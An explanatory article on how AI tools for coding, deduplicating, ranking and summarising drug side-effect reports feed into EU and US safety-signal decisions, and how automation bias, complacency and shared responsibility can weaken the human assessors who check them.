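# Automation bias and human oversight of AI-generated drug safety signals

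## From a side-effect report to a regulatory decision

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, mostly after they are on sale. Clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every side effect, and they yield little data on older patients or people who take several drugs at once. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of suspected side effects for as long as a drug is on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares the work with national agencies and its own safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). Their findings can lead to a new warning on the label, a restriction on who may take the drug or, in extreme cases, its withdrawal.

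Regulators receive far more side-effect reports than people can read closely. EudraVigilance, the EU's database, took in nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). In *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance*, two FDA officials, Ball and Dal Pan (2022), wrote that the agency was receiving nearly two million reports a year from companies and several hundred thousand more from the public. Regulators and companies have long used software to handle these reports, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, code, summarise and rank them. They rely on a human expert, the safety assessor, to catch the software's errors. How well that works depends on the stage at which the assessor is involved and how much of the original evidence they still see.

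### From the clinic to the database

In a hypothetical case, a 61-year-old woman starts a new tablet for high blood pressure, and three weeks later her skin turns yellow. Blood tests show acute liver injury. Her doctor stops the tablet, and she recovers within a month. The doctor reports the case to the manufacturer, and the woman also reports it to the regulator through its online form.

Each of them has produced a case report, a record of one patient's suspected side effect (officially an individual case safety report, or ICSR). A report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. The company's staff check for these four elements, as Ball and Dal Pan describe. They then decide whether the event is serious and whether the label already mentions it, ask the doctor for missing facts and send the report to the regulator in a standard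 electronic format. The format has fixed fields, such as age, dose and dates, and a free-text narrative, which often holds valuable information that nobody entered in the fields. In the woman's case, the narrative might be the only place where the doctor mentioned that she was also taking a herbal remedy.

A person or program then has to translate "skin turned yellow" into a term from MedDRA, the international dictionary of medical terms for regulatory reports. Regulators usually count reports by "preferred term", the dictionary's second most specific level. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) endorses that level but warns that some preferred terms are in effect synonyms, because one couldn't expect a doctor with a single patient to choose between them. If one coder picks "jaundice" and another "hepatitis", the same illness goes into two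 counts.

The woman's case may now be in the database twice, in different words. If her doctor also publishes it in a journal, every company that sells the substance could file it again, and EMA runs a literature-monitoring service partly to prevent this. Companies have also added to the problem while trying to improve reports. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* relays a senior regulator's complaint that firms were downloading reports, reworking them and sending them back with no new facts from the original source. The database links follow-up reports to the first report, so EudraVigilance holds more reports (over 31.2 million) than cases (nearly 17.9 million). An unlinked duplicate counts as another patient until someone finds it.

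### The screening statistic

With too many reports to read one by one, regulators screen the counts first. The usual tool is disproportionality, a statistical comparison showing that reports name an event more often with one drug than with others in the same database. It needs four numbers. For the blood-pressure tablet, suppose they are these:

| | Reports that name liver injury | Reports that do not |
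|---|---|---|
| Reports that name the tablet | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| Reports that do not name the tablet | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (a/b)/(c/d). The odds of liver injury are 30 to 970, or about 0.031, among reports on the tablet, and 1,000 to 99,000, or about 0.010, among reports on everything else. The ROR is therefore about 3.1. A value near 1 would mean no association in the reporting.

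Small counts make the ratio unstable, so analysts add a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ROR, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiate the two results. Here the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.4. Nearly all of its width comes from the smallest cell, the 30 reports.

A screening rule turns this into a yes or no. In a validation study in EMA's catalogue, Alvarez and colleagues flagged a drug and an event when at least three reports named both and the lower end of the interval was above 1. They used the proportional reporting ratio, which is similar to the ROR but compares proportions instead of odds. The tablet's ratio is 3.0, and it easily meets both criteria.

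If 15 of the 30 reports are duplicates of the other 15, then a = 15 and the ROR falls to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.6. The lower end is below 1, so the signal disappears. The first calculation counted 15 people twice, and correcting it doesn't change the drug's actual risk.

The ratio can also be misleadingly low. Suppose all 30 liver cases are real, and a news story about headaches prompts 1,500 extra headache reports for the same tablet. These raise b to 2,470, and the ROR for liver injury drops to about 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7), which hides the real cluster. FDA (2024) accordingly warns reviewers in its best practices for staff that a lack of disproportionality does not rule out a signal.

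Still, according to EMA, disproportionality analysis has detected many adverse reactions earlier than the other methods in use, and its values correlate with the relative risks that epidemiological studies later estimate. The thresholds matter more than the choice of formula. Very low thresholds give an agency's assessors more false leads than they can handle, while overly high ones cause the agency to find real reactions late or miss them entirely.

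### What the counts leave out

A report database does not record how many people take a drug. Thirty reports of liver injury among 3,000 users of the tablet would be one per 100, an alarming rate. Thirty among three million would be one per 100,000, possibly fewer than would occur in that group without the drug. FDA can divide the number of reports by an estimate of prescriptions dispensed, but it treats the result as context rather than an incidence rate because the two figures come from different sources and the prescription figure is a projection.

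The share of cases that goes unreported is also unknown. An opinion piece in The Scientist gives an expert estimate that only about 10 percent of adverse events are reported. That is an average at best, and the share changes, so multiplying the tablet's 30 reports by ten would not give a reliable count of cases. Reports jump after press coverage, and EMA lists publicity about unfounded concerns among the reasons reporting can rise with no change in a drug's safety.

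The woman's liver may have failed because of the tablet, the herbal remedy, a virus or gallstones. Spontaneous reports seldom establish the cause. But FDA accepts that a well-documented case of a rare event that drugs usually cause can strongly suggest a causal link or even establish one. So can a case in which the symptom returned when the patient took the drug again. An assessor has to read the individual reports to find these details, because ratios do not include them.

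### Who decides in the European Union

A safety signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm. The link deserves investigation but is not yet proven to be causal. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) lists the EU's six steps from signal to action: detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and recommendation.

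Who looks first depends on the licence. If the tablet has a single licence for the whole EU, EMA's own staff monitor it; if it has national licences, a lead member state usually monitors it for the others. They read a summary at this stage. EMA's staff start from the electronic Reaction Monitoring Report, which EMA's *Pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes as an extract from EudraVigilance that groups reactions by MedDRA term for each substance and lets the user apply filters and thresholds. They also watch the literature and what other regulators do.

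During validation, the assessor examines the individual cases. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) lists what to check. The assessor checks whether the product information already mentions the reaction and how many cases remain after duplicates are removed, which should reveal that the tablet's 30 reports describe 15 people. The assessor then counts how many of the remaining cases support a link through plausible timing, recovery after the drug was stopped or the absence of another cause. Other checks cover whether the cases are consistent with each other, whether there is a likely mechanism and how severe the harm is.

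If the signal passes the earlier checks, a PRAC member who acts as rapporteur for the drug (or the lead member state, for national licences) has 30 days to decide whether the committee should discuss it. A decision to discuss the signal does not imply that the drug caused the harm. PRAC then ranks the signal by its likely effect on public health and names a rapporteur to lead the assessment. It often asks the company that developed the drug for further data. The company usually has two months to answer, and PRAC takes another 60 days to assess the reply. PRAC may then choose routine monitoring, a change to the product information, a letter to doctors, a new safety study or a referral, which is a formal EU review that can end in suspension or withdrawal. For drugs with an EU-wide licence, EMA's main scientific committee uses silent adoption to endorse any regulatory action.

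Few potential signals reach PRAC. EMA reports that its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025. PRAC took up 60 confirmed signals that year, of which EMA had validated 33 and member states 27. So about 97% of the potential signals that EMA reviews go no further at that time. Those that do reach PRAC often have consequences. Of the 71 signals it assessed in 2024, 32 led to changes in product information and 14 to routine monitoring, according to figures relayed by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS).

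PRAC therefore never sees most of what the first assessor sees, and it does not routinely review rejected signals. A wrongly closed signal can come back when new reports arrive, and companies must also monitor EudraVigilance for their own products.

### Who decides in the United States

FDA's reviewers focus more on individual reports, at least for new drugs. During a product's first three years on the market, FDA tells them to screen new reports, generally every week. For older products, the weekly screening covers only events that FDA has marked for close attention, and data mining, FDA's term for automated disproportionality screening, is done at least once a year.

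FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) sets out the internal process to follow when a reviewer finds something serious. One staff member may decide whether the signal merits an evaluation, though colleagues from other offices often take part. This triage should generally take no more than 45 days and can rely on crude report counts, crude estimates of the drug's use and an initial literature search. A reviewer who closes the signal explains why in two or three sentences.

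Evaluation requires a team, which can review the full set of reports, the literature and the trial data, and can request a study in health-care records. The team has six months if the risk could affect public health or the drug's balance of benefit and risk, and twelve months otherwise. The team's lead recommends calling the risk identified, indeterminate or refuted, and a senior official, the Signatory Authority, decides. On some teams the same person spots the signal, leads the evaluation and signs the decision.

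In both the US and Europe, the central task is causality assessment, which means judging how likely it is that the drug caused the event, either in one patient or across a whole set of evidence. FDA asks reviewers to weigh the timing, precedents with similar drugs, biological plausibility, the quality of the information and other possible causes. Experts have tried to standardise this weighing, but FDA notes that none of their methods has been validated. Ball and Dal Pan call the usual practice "global introspection", in which an expert considers everything together and reaches a view. An assessor who is unsure of a case therefore usually has no known correct answer to check against, and neither does anyone who later wants to know whether software led the assessor to the wrong conclusion.

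If the team finds a real risk, FDA can require a new warning on the label, a further study or a special safety programme that limits how doctors prescribe the drug. It can also suspend or withdraw the drug's approval. The public may learn of the possible risk earlier, from FDA's quarterly list of drugs under evaluation, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. FDA draws the list from its reporting database, which has been part of a new system called AEMS since March 2026, and stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has found that the drug carries the risk.

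### Three kinds of software

The software used in this process differs in ways that matter for oversight, though people often call all of it AI. Disproportionality analysis is arithmetic on four counts, so anyone with the counts can redo it by hand and get the same answer.

Machine learning works from examples. Ball and Dal Pan describe how FDA researchers trained a program to sort reports by whether they contain enough information to judge causality, using reports that experts had already sorted. Nobody wrote down the program's rules, so an outsider judges it by how often it agrees with experts on reports that were not used to train it.

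Generative AI, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots, produces new text. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a consensus report from an international council of medical science bodies, includes use cases in which such models extract data from incoming reports and summarise large collections of safety documents. A fluent summary can still be wrong, and detecting errors requires source review, which means checking the output against the original report, medical record or paper.

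From here on, an AI-generated signal means one that an AI system proposed, ranked or summarised, or whose evidence it selected, before a human judged it. The tablet signal would not qualify on its ROR of 3.1 alone, but it would if a language model wrote the digest of the 30 reports that the assessor reads at validation.

### Automation bias and the human role

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Suppose a program labels the woman's report "unlikely to be related". An assessor shows automation bias by accepting the label without opening the narrative, where the doctor describes her recovery after stopping the tablet. Misjudging the case after reading everything would be an ordinary mistake.

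Researchers divide the resulting errors into two types. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the software ranks the liver reports near the bottom of the list, the assessor never scrolls that far, and patients keep taking a harmful drug. A commission error means following the system's output when it is wrong. This happens when the software flags the tablet because of 30 reports and the assessor passes the signal on without noticing the 15 duplicates. Doctors may then steer patients away from a drug that did no harm.

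Regulators and companies can arrange human oversight in two ways. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person can intervene in every decision the system contributes to. For example, a model might draft a summary of each case report, which an assessor accepts or corrects before it enters the file. Ball and Dal Pan argued in 2022 that the algorithms available at the time needed this kind of control. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and checks some of its outputs. A program might merge suspected duplicate reports overnight, with an assessor reviewing a sample of the merges each month. If it wrongly merges the reports of two different patients with liver injury and the sample doesn't include that merge, no one notices that the case count is one too low.

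## Where AI enters the process and what it hands to the reviewer

Regulators and companies use AI, or are testing it, for six tasks, including merging duplicates. In each task, the assessor receives something smaller and tidier than the software's input.

| Task | What the software takes in | What it hands on | What the assessor sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and coding | Forms, emails, articles, narratives | Completed fields and standard terms | The fields; the source only on opening it | Live for drug names and translation; form-filling by a language model in trials |
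| Duplicate detection | Pairs of reports | One reference report per patient | A lower case count | Live at FDA, EMA and the global database |
| Triage | Single reports | A priority | The top of the queue first | Live in Sweden and at some companies |
| Signal ranking | Counts and other features of all reports | A ranked or shortened list | The pairs still on the list | Ranking live; automatic dismissal in studies only |
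| Causality support | Facts about one case | A category or probability | A verdict beside the case | Live at a regional centre; otherwise mostly studies |
| Summaries | Many reports or long documents | A page of prose | The prose; the reports only on checking | Early trials |

### Extraction and coding

In a proof of concept that CIOMS describes, an industry team used OpenAI's GPT-4 to fill in case-report fields from source documents. Software first put the documents into a uniform format. The model then received a template listing the facts to extract, with hints about where to find them. A final step matched its answers to the permitted values for each field. Staff checked every field and could see key terms highlighted in the original.

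Match scores ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical-study reports and from 60% to 100% for reports from patient support programmes, which companies run for people taking their drugs. The team also randomly assigned four experienced professionals to work by hand or from pre-filled fields. Pre-filling saved an estimated 39% of the time, about 20 minutes a case, and 2.4 of about 69 data points per case needed correcting. But a timing trial with four people can't show whether someone who starts from pre-filled fields overlooks errors they would not have made by hand.

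Free-text narratives are harder. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, compared two models on about 800 FDA reports in which people had marked the safety-relevant concepts. BioBERT, a small model for biomedical text, was trained on 80% of the reports and tested on the rest. Llama-4, a large general-purpose model, was given instructions but was not trained on the reports.

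The researchers, all FDA staff, scored both models with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of extracted items that are right) and recall (R, the share of the right items that the model found) as 2PR/(P + R). BioBERT scored 0.54 and Llama-4 scored 0.42. On a set of vaccine reports, they scored 0.53 and 0.31. Under the strict scoring, returning "liver injury" where the experts had marked "acute liver injury" counted as a boundary error. Llama-4 also returned made-up positions in the text and confused categories.

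Wu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a judgment of large models, and Llama-4 might have done better if it had been given examples. Still, both scores are far below the GPT-4 team's results, partly because the scoring was strict and probably also because a form covers a known list of facts, while a narrative can contain anything.

For coding, Wu and colleagues cite ALIGN, a system in which a language model proposes several MedDRA terms and then evaluates them. It chose the right term 87% to 90% of the time, though its developers built it for clinical-trial records. Automated coding of drug names is already routine in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of side-effect reports, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains.

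Translation often comes before any of this. CIOMS describes a company and its vendor that have used an AI translator since 2021, first for Portuguese reports and then for five more languages. A human translator still checks every output, and fewer than 10% now need correction. The team is therefore considering checking only a sample, which would change the process from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop. A mistranslation outside the sample would then go to the coder as if the reporter had written it.

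### Duplicate detection

Some organisations have used AI to find duplicate reports since at least the 2010s. The most detailed account in the CIOMS report concerns an unnamed regulator, evidently FDA, because the reviewers use FDA's InfoViP display. The agency had more than 28 million old reports to check and was receiving about 8,000 new ones a day.

Comparing every pair of old reports would take about 390 trillion comparisons, so the software first discards pairs that differ too much in basic data such as patient demographics. For the remaining pairs, it compares the fields and narratives and calculates two similarity scores. It links pairs above a set threshold into networks, then splits the networks into tight groups. In each group, it picks the most representative report as the reference case and flags the rest as duplicates.

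An early version of the matching algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set on biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms). Of the pairs it flagged, 95% in the vaccine set and 100% in the biologics set were duplicates. Refined versions scored above 0.9 in some tests on drug reports, on a measure like F1 that combines these two rates. The finished pipeline also outperformed the regulator's existing methods on 2,300 reports labelled by medical reviewers.

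How much this helps depends on the case. Of the 30 liver reports for the blood-pressure tablet, 15 were copies, and software with a 77% detection rate would remove about 12 of them. The remaining 18 reports would still produce a false signal, with an ROR of 1.8 (interval 1.1 to 2.9). The software would have to detect 14 of the 15 copies to remove the signal.

People can't confirm the pipeline's daily output, and CIOMS notes that the regulator had no solid quality-assurance plan yet. No one had investigated how the merged data affect signal detection, either. The account describes leaving the flagged reports out of data mining as current practice in one passage and as a plan in another. A medical reviewer can open a group of duplicates in InfoViP and change the reference case, but only while working on that set of cases.

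The monitoring centre in Uppsala finds duplicate reports with an algorithm called vigiMatch, which compares patient details, drugs and descriptions of the event. Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in a review also titled *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, say such tools make data cleaner and signals more trustworthy. Wu and colleagues say duplicate detection cuts manual work by up to 60%. They also think reviewers have adopted it more readily than other AI because it compares reports much as a person would.

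### Triage and signal ranking

Triage software gives each incoming report a priority. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some drug companies use it routinely, according to CIOMS. It could save reviewers time. Algarvio and colleagues cite a study in which a neural network processed free-text hospital reports, improved the detection of allergic reactions by 24% and reduced the need for manual review by 64%. But because people read fewer reports, a serious case with a low priority may wait a long time for a human reader.

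Regulators have ranked drug-event pairs by disproportionality since the late 1990s. Researchers have since built models that also use the reports' geographic spread and completeness, and how soon after treatment the reaction began. Predictive models are in routine use for VigiBase and at Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre. Software also groups similar reports in VigiBase, which is a clear improvement on counting one term at a time because it can bring together cases that coders filed under different terms.

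Other software shortens the list by looking for alternative explanations. CIOMS includes a study of galcanezumab, a migraine drug, in which researchers automatically selected comparison drugs from the same class or with the same use, then calculated disproportionality against each one. A statistical method called a conditional inference tree then identified other medicines that appeared unusually often in the reports behind a signal. If such a medicine had the same reaction on its label, the researchers removed those reports and repeated the calculation.

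This dismissed 20% of the signals in the comparison with erenumab, a drug of the same class, and 14% and 13% in the comparisons with two older drugs, topiramate and amitriptyline. For the remaining signals, the researchers estimated that 15% to 26% fewer cases would need manual validation.

These percentages measure saved work and would be the same even if some of the dismissed signals had been real. The researchers call for further validation. When a patient also takes another drug that can cause the reaction, the first drug may still be responsible, either alone or together with the other. The tablet's signal ended when 15 reports were removed as duplicates, and it would also end if 15 real patients were excluded because they were taking a cholesterol drug whose label lists liver injury.

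### Causality support

A company's causality assessment helps determine whether it must send the regulator an expedited report of a case, so software that influences the assessment can affect when the regulator learns of the case. In a study that CIOMS summarises, a drug company trained a model on 50,000 cases that medical experts had already judged. The model's inputs included the timing of the reaction, the patient's history, the reporter's opinion, whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again and whether the drug's label already listed it.

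The model was a Bayesian network, which combines the probabilities of several linked facts. Its structure followed a decision tree that the company had developed in consultation with drug safety physicians, and it performed better than a version that learned its structure from the data alone. On 20,000 further cases, it identified 90% of the drug-event pairs that experts had judged related. The experts disagreed with the model on about 22% of the pairs it classified as related.

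The experts' judgement served as the answer key, so these figures measure agreement with experts, not whether the drug caused the harm. Because the model uses the label as an input, it could also lean towards "unrelated" for new reactions, which are not yet on the label and which signal detection exists to find. The company tested the model only on solicited reports, which it gathers through organised programmes, because it considered errors there less harmful.

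The regional pharmacovigilance centre in Porto routinely uses a similar network, and experts there defined the links between the facts. Algarvio and colleagues, some of whom work at the centre, report that processing times fell from days to hours, with high agreement between the tool and the experts.

Large language models are less reliable here. In a pilot on a single set of cases, Wu and colleagues found that a model and human reviewers mostly agreed on clear cases, but on ambiguous ones the model tended to treat causality as assessable where the reviewers had decided they couldn't judge. This evidence is limited, and human judgment is an imperfect standard, since experts sorting cases into two causality classes agree fully on only about 61% of them. But when a model gives a verdict on cases that reviewers would call unassessable, it hides the cases that most need further questions to the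 doctor.

### Summaries and database queries

Language models can also condense many case reports into a short text. Wu and colleagues cite strong results for summaries elsewhere in medicine, but warn that a coherent summary can omit clinically important details or overstate the evidence for a causal link. There is little measured evidence of how often this happens in pharmacovigilance.

A language model can also affect which reports a reviewer reads at all. Safety scientists often depend on technical colleagues to turn their questions into SQL database queries. In another study that CIOMS summarises, researchers used GPT-4 to write the queries. When the model was given only the database's structure, 8.3% of its queries passed the researchers' test. After they added a document that explained the business context, 78.3% did. A query that runs smoothly but returns only 24 of the tablet's 30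 reports would be more harmful than one that fails outright, because the user notices an outright failure.

### FDA's new reporting system and other live tools

FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) in March 2026 to replace seven older databases. According to FDA, those databases together handled about six million reports a year. This is much higher than the figure for drugs alone because it includes reports on medical devices, vaccines, food, cosmetics, tobacco and animal products. AEMS started with drug and vaccine reports, and FDA planned to add the remaining products by the end of May. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and FDA expects it to save about $120 million over five years.

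It is harder to establish how much of AEMS is AI. Fox News' *FDA launches new AI-powered system to track drug and vaccine side effects* described the platform as "backed by artificial intelligence", but the agency's launch announcement mentioned no AI function. Elsewhere, FDA names two AI functions, redaction (removing details that could identify a patient) and digitisation (turning documents into usable data). Digitisation happens at the start of the process, so a misread dose or date would enter the record that every later step uses.

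In late April, Deswal (2026) reported in *ThinkTrends' Agentic AI Goes Live At FDA* that a ThinkTrends system was processing adverse event reports at the FDA "at scale". Agentic AI plans and carries out several steps by itself. Wu and colleagues favour a design in which a language model coordinates the work and calls on smaller models, dictionaries and fixed rules for specific tasks, with each call logged so that people can trace errors. The launch does not show that the ThinkTrends system is accurate, and Wu and colleagues' paper, published four months later, gives no performance figures for it. They still conclude that final decisions must remain under human oversight.

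In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that high-level turnover had put the pace of FDA's AI strategy in doubt. Under Executive Order 14434, FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence".

The public sees less processed AEMS data than FDA's reviewers do. The dashboard still contains duplicates and doesn't calculate disproportionality, according to The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*. Outsiders who run the calculation without removing the duplicates can therefore produce a false signal like the tablet's, and real-time publication lets them do so sooner.

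Less is public about tools used elsewhere. CIOMS lists literature surveillance for EudraVigilance as a routine use of AI, but notes that several of EMA's other tools don't yet have their own scientific publications. Drug companies may rely largely on vendors' software, whose workings are not public. This makes it hard to compare error rates across the industry, or to know whether several companies share the same flaw because they bought the same product.

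### The vaccine-report tool

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, is developing a generative AI tool for the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can report a suspected vaccine injury to this database, which FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to HHS's 2025 inventory of AI uses, the tool is meant to find patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about vaccines' negative effects.

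The inventory HHS released in early 2026 listed the tool as not yet deployed. An earlier inventory showed that development had begun in late 2023, according to *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a Wired story republished by Mother Jones. That was more than a year before Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary.

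Critics worry more about what Kennedy might do with the software's output than about the software itself. VAERS has no control group and, like the drug databases, no record of how many people received the product, so a hypothesis drawn from it needs testing in other data. Leslie Lenert, a former CDC informatics director, told Wired that some people at FDA already treated the database as more than exploratory. In a memo, Vinay Prasad, who headed FDA's vaccine centre at the time, reportedly blamed the Covid-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least 10 children without citing evidence. FDA staff had previously reviewed the reports of those deaths. That dispute arose without generative AI, but a tool that turns raw reports into plausible written hypotheses could supply material for many more.

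The tool also has a serious case in its favor. VAERS has helped reveal real harms, including a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccines. Lenert noted that government scientists had used older language-processing methods on the reports for years. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, thought language models could detect safety problems nobody had noticed. He also expected many false alerts and worried that the CDC, after deep staffing cuts, might not be able to follow them up.

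He expects false alerts for a statistical reason. Suppose a program tests 10,000 vaccine-event combinations, none of which reflects a real effect, and each has a 2.5% probability of crossing the alert threshold by chance. The program would return about 250 false alerts, and a language model could write a convincing explanation for each.

The reports may soon change. In October 2026, HHS announced a wider effort to document health problems after vaccination, including a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS. HHS will also require electronic health records to capture these problems, and CDC is updating VAERS, according to *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* in The Straits Times. The article doesn't mention the AI tool, so any effect on the tool is an inference.

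Paying doctors to report could reduce under-reporting, and doctors can supply diagnoses and test results that the public often can't. But payment could also create false patterns if doctors report unevenly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports on one vaccine name a nerve disorder, as do 2,000 of 100,000 reports on other vaccines. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is 1.0. If payment tripled every kind of report for every vaccine, the ROR would stay the same. But if payment and publicity tripled only the reports of that disorder after that vaccine, the count would rise from 20 to 60 and the ROR to 3.0, with no change in the vaccine's risk. Payment would also create more duplicates to detect when a doctor and a parent report the same child's case.

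### How an early error reaches the decision

Researchers who study AI in causality assessment usually leave out the clerical steps. In *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, for example, Ohta, Ota and Ohta (2026) plan a review that excludes coding, duplicate detection and case routing unless a tool explicitly supports a causal judgement. This is a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but errors in these steps can determine whether anyone makes a causal judgement.

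Suppose all 30 liver reports on the blood-pressure tablet are genuine and describe different people. Coding software files eight of them under a skin term because the patients wrote only that they had turned yellow. Duplicate detection software wrongly merges four of the remaining reports into other cases. A program that looks for alternative causes then sets aside six more because those patients were taking another drug that can harm the liver.

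| After this step | Liver reports on the tablet | Other reports on the tablet | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports correct | 30 | 970 | 3.1 (2.1 to 4.4) |
| Eight filed under a skin term | 22 | 978 | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.4) |
| Four wrongly merged | 18 | 978 | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.9) |
| Six set aside | 12 | 978 | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.2) |

None of the three errors would have removed the signal by itself, but together they push the lower end of the interval below 1, and the tablet drops off the list. The assessor sees an ROR of 1.2, and nothing on the screen shows that three AI systems produced it.

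How much coding errors weaken a signal depends on how they are distributed across drugs. If the coding software misfiled the same share of liver reports for every drug, the comparison group would lose liver reports too, and the ROR would stay at about 3. The tablet's signal weakens because the errors are concentrated in its reports. This could happen if most of those reports came from patients rather than doctors, or were written in a language that the software translates badly. Software that is 90% accurate across a whole database can therefore be much less accurate for one drug.

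Human approval at an early step doesn't necessarily make an AI error easier to find later. Once a staff member accepts a suggested code, the database may hold only the code, with no record that AI suggested it. If a company physician accepts a model's classification of a case as "unrelated" to the drug, the case can lose its expedited reporting status, and the regulator then receives only the physician's assessment.

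False signals are easier to catch than missed ones. If missed duplicates inflate the tablet's count, the signal goes to an assessor, who opens the 30 reports and can find the copies. But if wrong codes and mistaken merges lower the count, no signal reaches validation, and nobody has a reason to open the reports. FDA reads new reports weekly during a drug's first three years on the market, which gives it a second chance to notice the problem. For an older drug, the eight patients' reports would probably stay misfiled under the skin term until someone searched for yellow skin as well as liver injury.

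## How trust and workload weaken the reviewer's check

An assessor can still correct a misfiled or badly summarised case report if she opens it. Whether she opens it, and how closely she reads it, depends partly on what she has learned from using the software.

Suppose a language model summarises case reports, and an assessor compares each summary with the original. In the first weeks she finds nearly all the summaries correct. Each comparison takes ten minutes, other cases are waiting, and nothing seems to go wrong when she skips one. She starts to skim the originals of cases that look routine, then stops opening them. Months later, one summary omits that a patient's jaundice came back when he took his blood-pressure tablet again. The summary reads well, so she closes the case without noticing the omission.

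She has moved her attention to work where it seems to achieve more, and the arithmetic supports her. If a comparison takes m minutes, a share e of the summaries contains an error, and she notices a share d of the errors in the cases she checks, then she spends m/(e × d) minutes for each error she catches. With ten minutes a case and d at 80%, the cost rises quickly as the software improves:

| Summaries with an error | Checking time per error caught |
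|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | about 21 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 208 hours, or 28 working days |

A missed sign of liver injury does the same damage whether it is the only error that year or one of a hundred. A manager looking at the last row might well stop the checks, but that would be sensible only if the errors were harmless.

### Complacency and calibrated trust

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described this pattern long before modern AI, largely in aviation. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, review this research as background to an experiment on hiring software. Researchers distinguish misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, from disuse, or relying on it too little when more reliance would give better results. Misuse often comes from complacency. A person supervising a reliable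 system monitors it less closely, or comes to doubt their own judgment when it conflicts with the output. Automation bias can follow, because someone who has stopped looking for other evidence has only the output to rely on.

The remedy in this theory is calibration, which means that a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability. Calibrated trust varies by task. An assessor might reasonably accept automated coding of drug names with few checks. The same assessor might still read every ambiguous case in full before accepting a model's causality verdict, because the model in Wu and colleagues' pilot tended to give verdicts where human reviewers had declined to.

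People can adjust their reliance on a system to its accuracy, to some extent. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach cite research in which users correctly judged a system's accuracy and relied on it accordingly, and other studies in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In their own online experiment, 260 people reviewed job applicants' scores that supposedly came from an algorithm. Participants who received biased scores changed more of them, although when asked, about 60% of that group had not noticed the bias. However, the bias recurred throughout the task, so participants had many chances to react to it.

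An assessor has much less to learn from when errors are rare. Suppose one summary in 200 contains a serious mistake, so a year's 1,000 summaries contain about five. If the assessor opens the original for one case in ten and notices 80% of the mistakes there, she will find an average of 0.4 mistakes a year, with about a two in three chance of finding none. If she found none, the tool would seem to her to have worked without fail all year. Even if she checked 200 summaries perfectly, she would have a 37% chance of finding no serious mistakes.

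When reviewers check less, they find fewer of the software's errors, so it looks more reliable and checking even less seems justified. Bad outcomes eventually correct this impression in many fields, but they often can't in pharmacovigilance, because causality assessments usually have no known correct answer and a patient whose liver was damaged by an overlooked drug risk may look like any other patient with liver disease.

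Disuse is also a problem. An assessor who finds one embarrassing mistake may ignore the tool for months, even though one error is nearly as poor a guide to its error rate as none. She may then ignore it when it ranks a real and unfamiliar reaction near the top of her list.

### How shared responsibility lowers effort

People tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. This can happen at many points in drug safety work. A company's data-entry staff know that a physician will see the case, and the physician knows that a regulator will. The regulator's first assessor knows that a committee will discuss anything important. Software also appears to share the work, and it has usually finished its part before any person begins.

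Suppose one reader working alone catches 80% of problems and misses 20%. Two independent readers who each catch 80% would together miss 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, which is worse than the single careful reader. To match that reader, each of the two must catch about 55%.

Evidence from laboratory search tasks suggests that adding a second person may not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that one group of researchers tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and that having two people search together did not improve detection. Each person may have made less effort, or both may have overlooked the same difficult targets, in which case extra effort might not have helped much.

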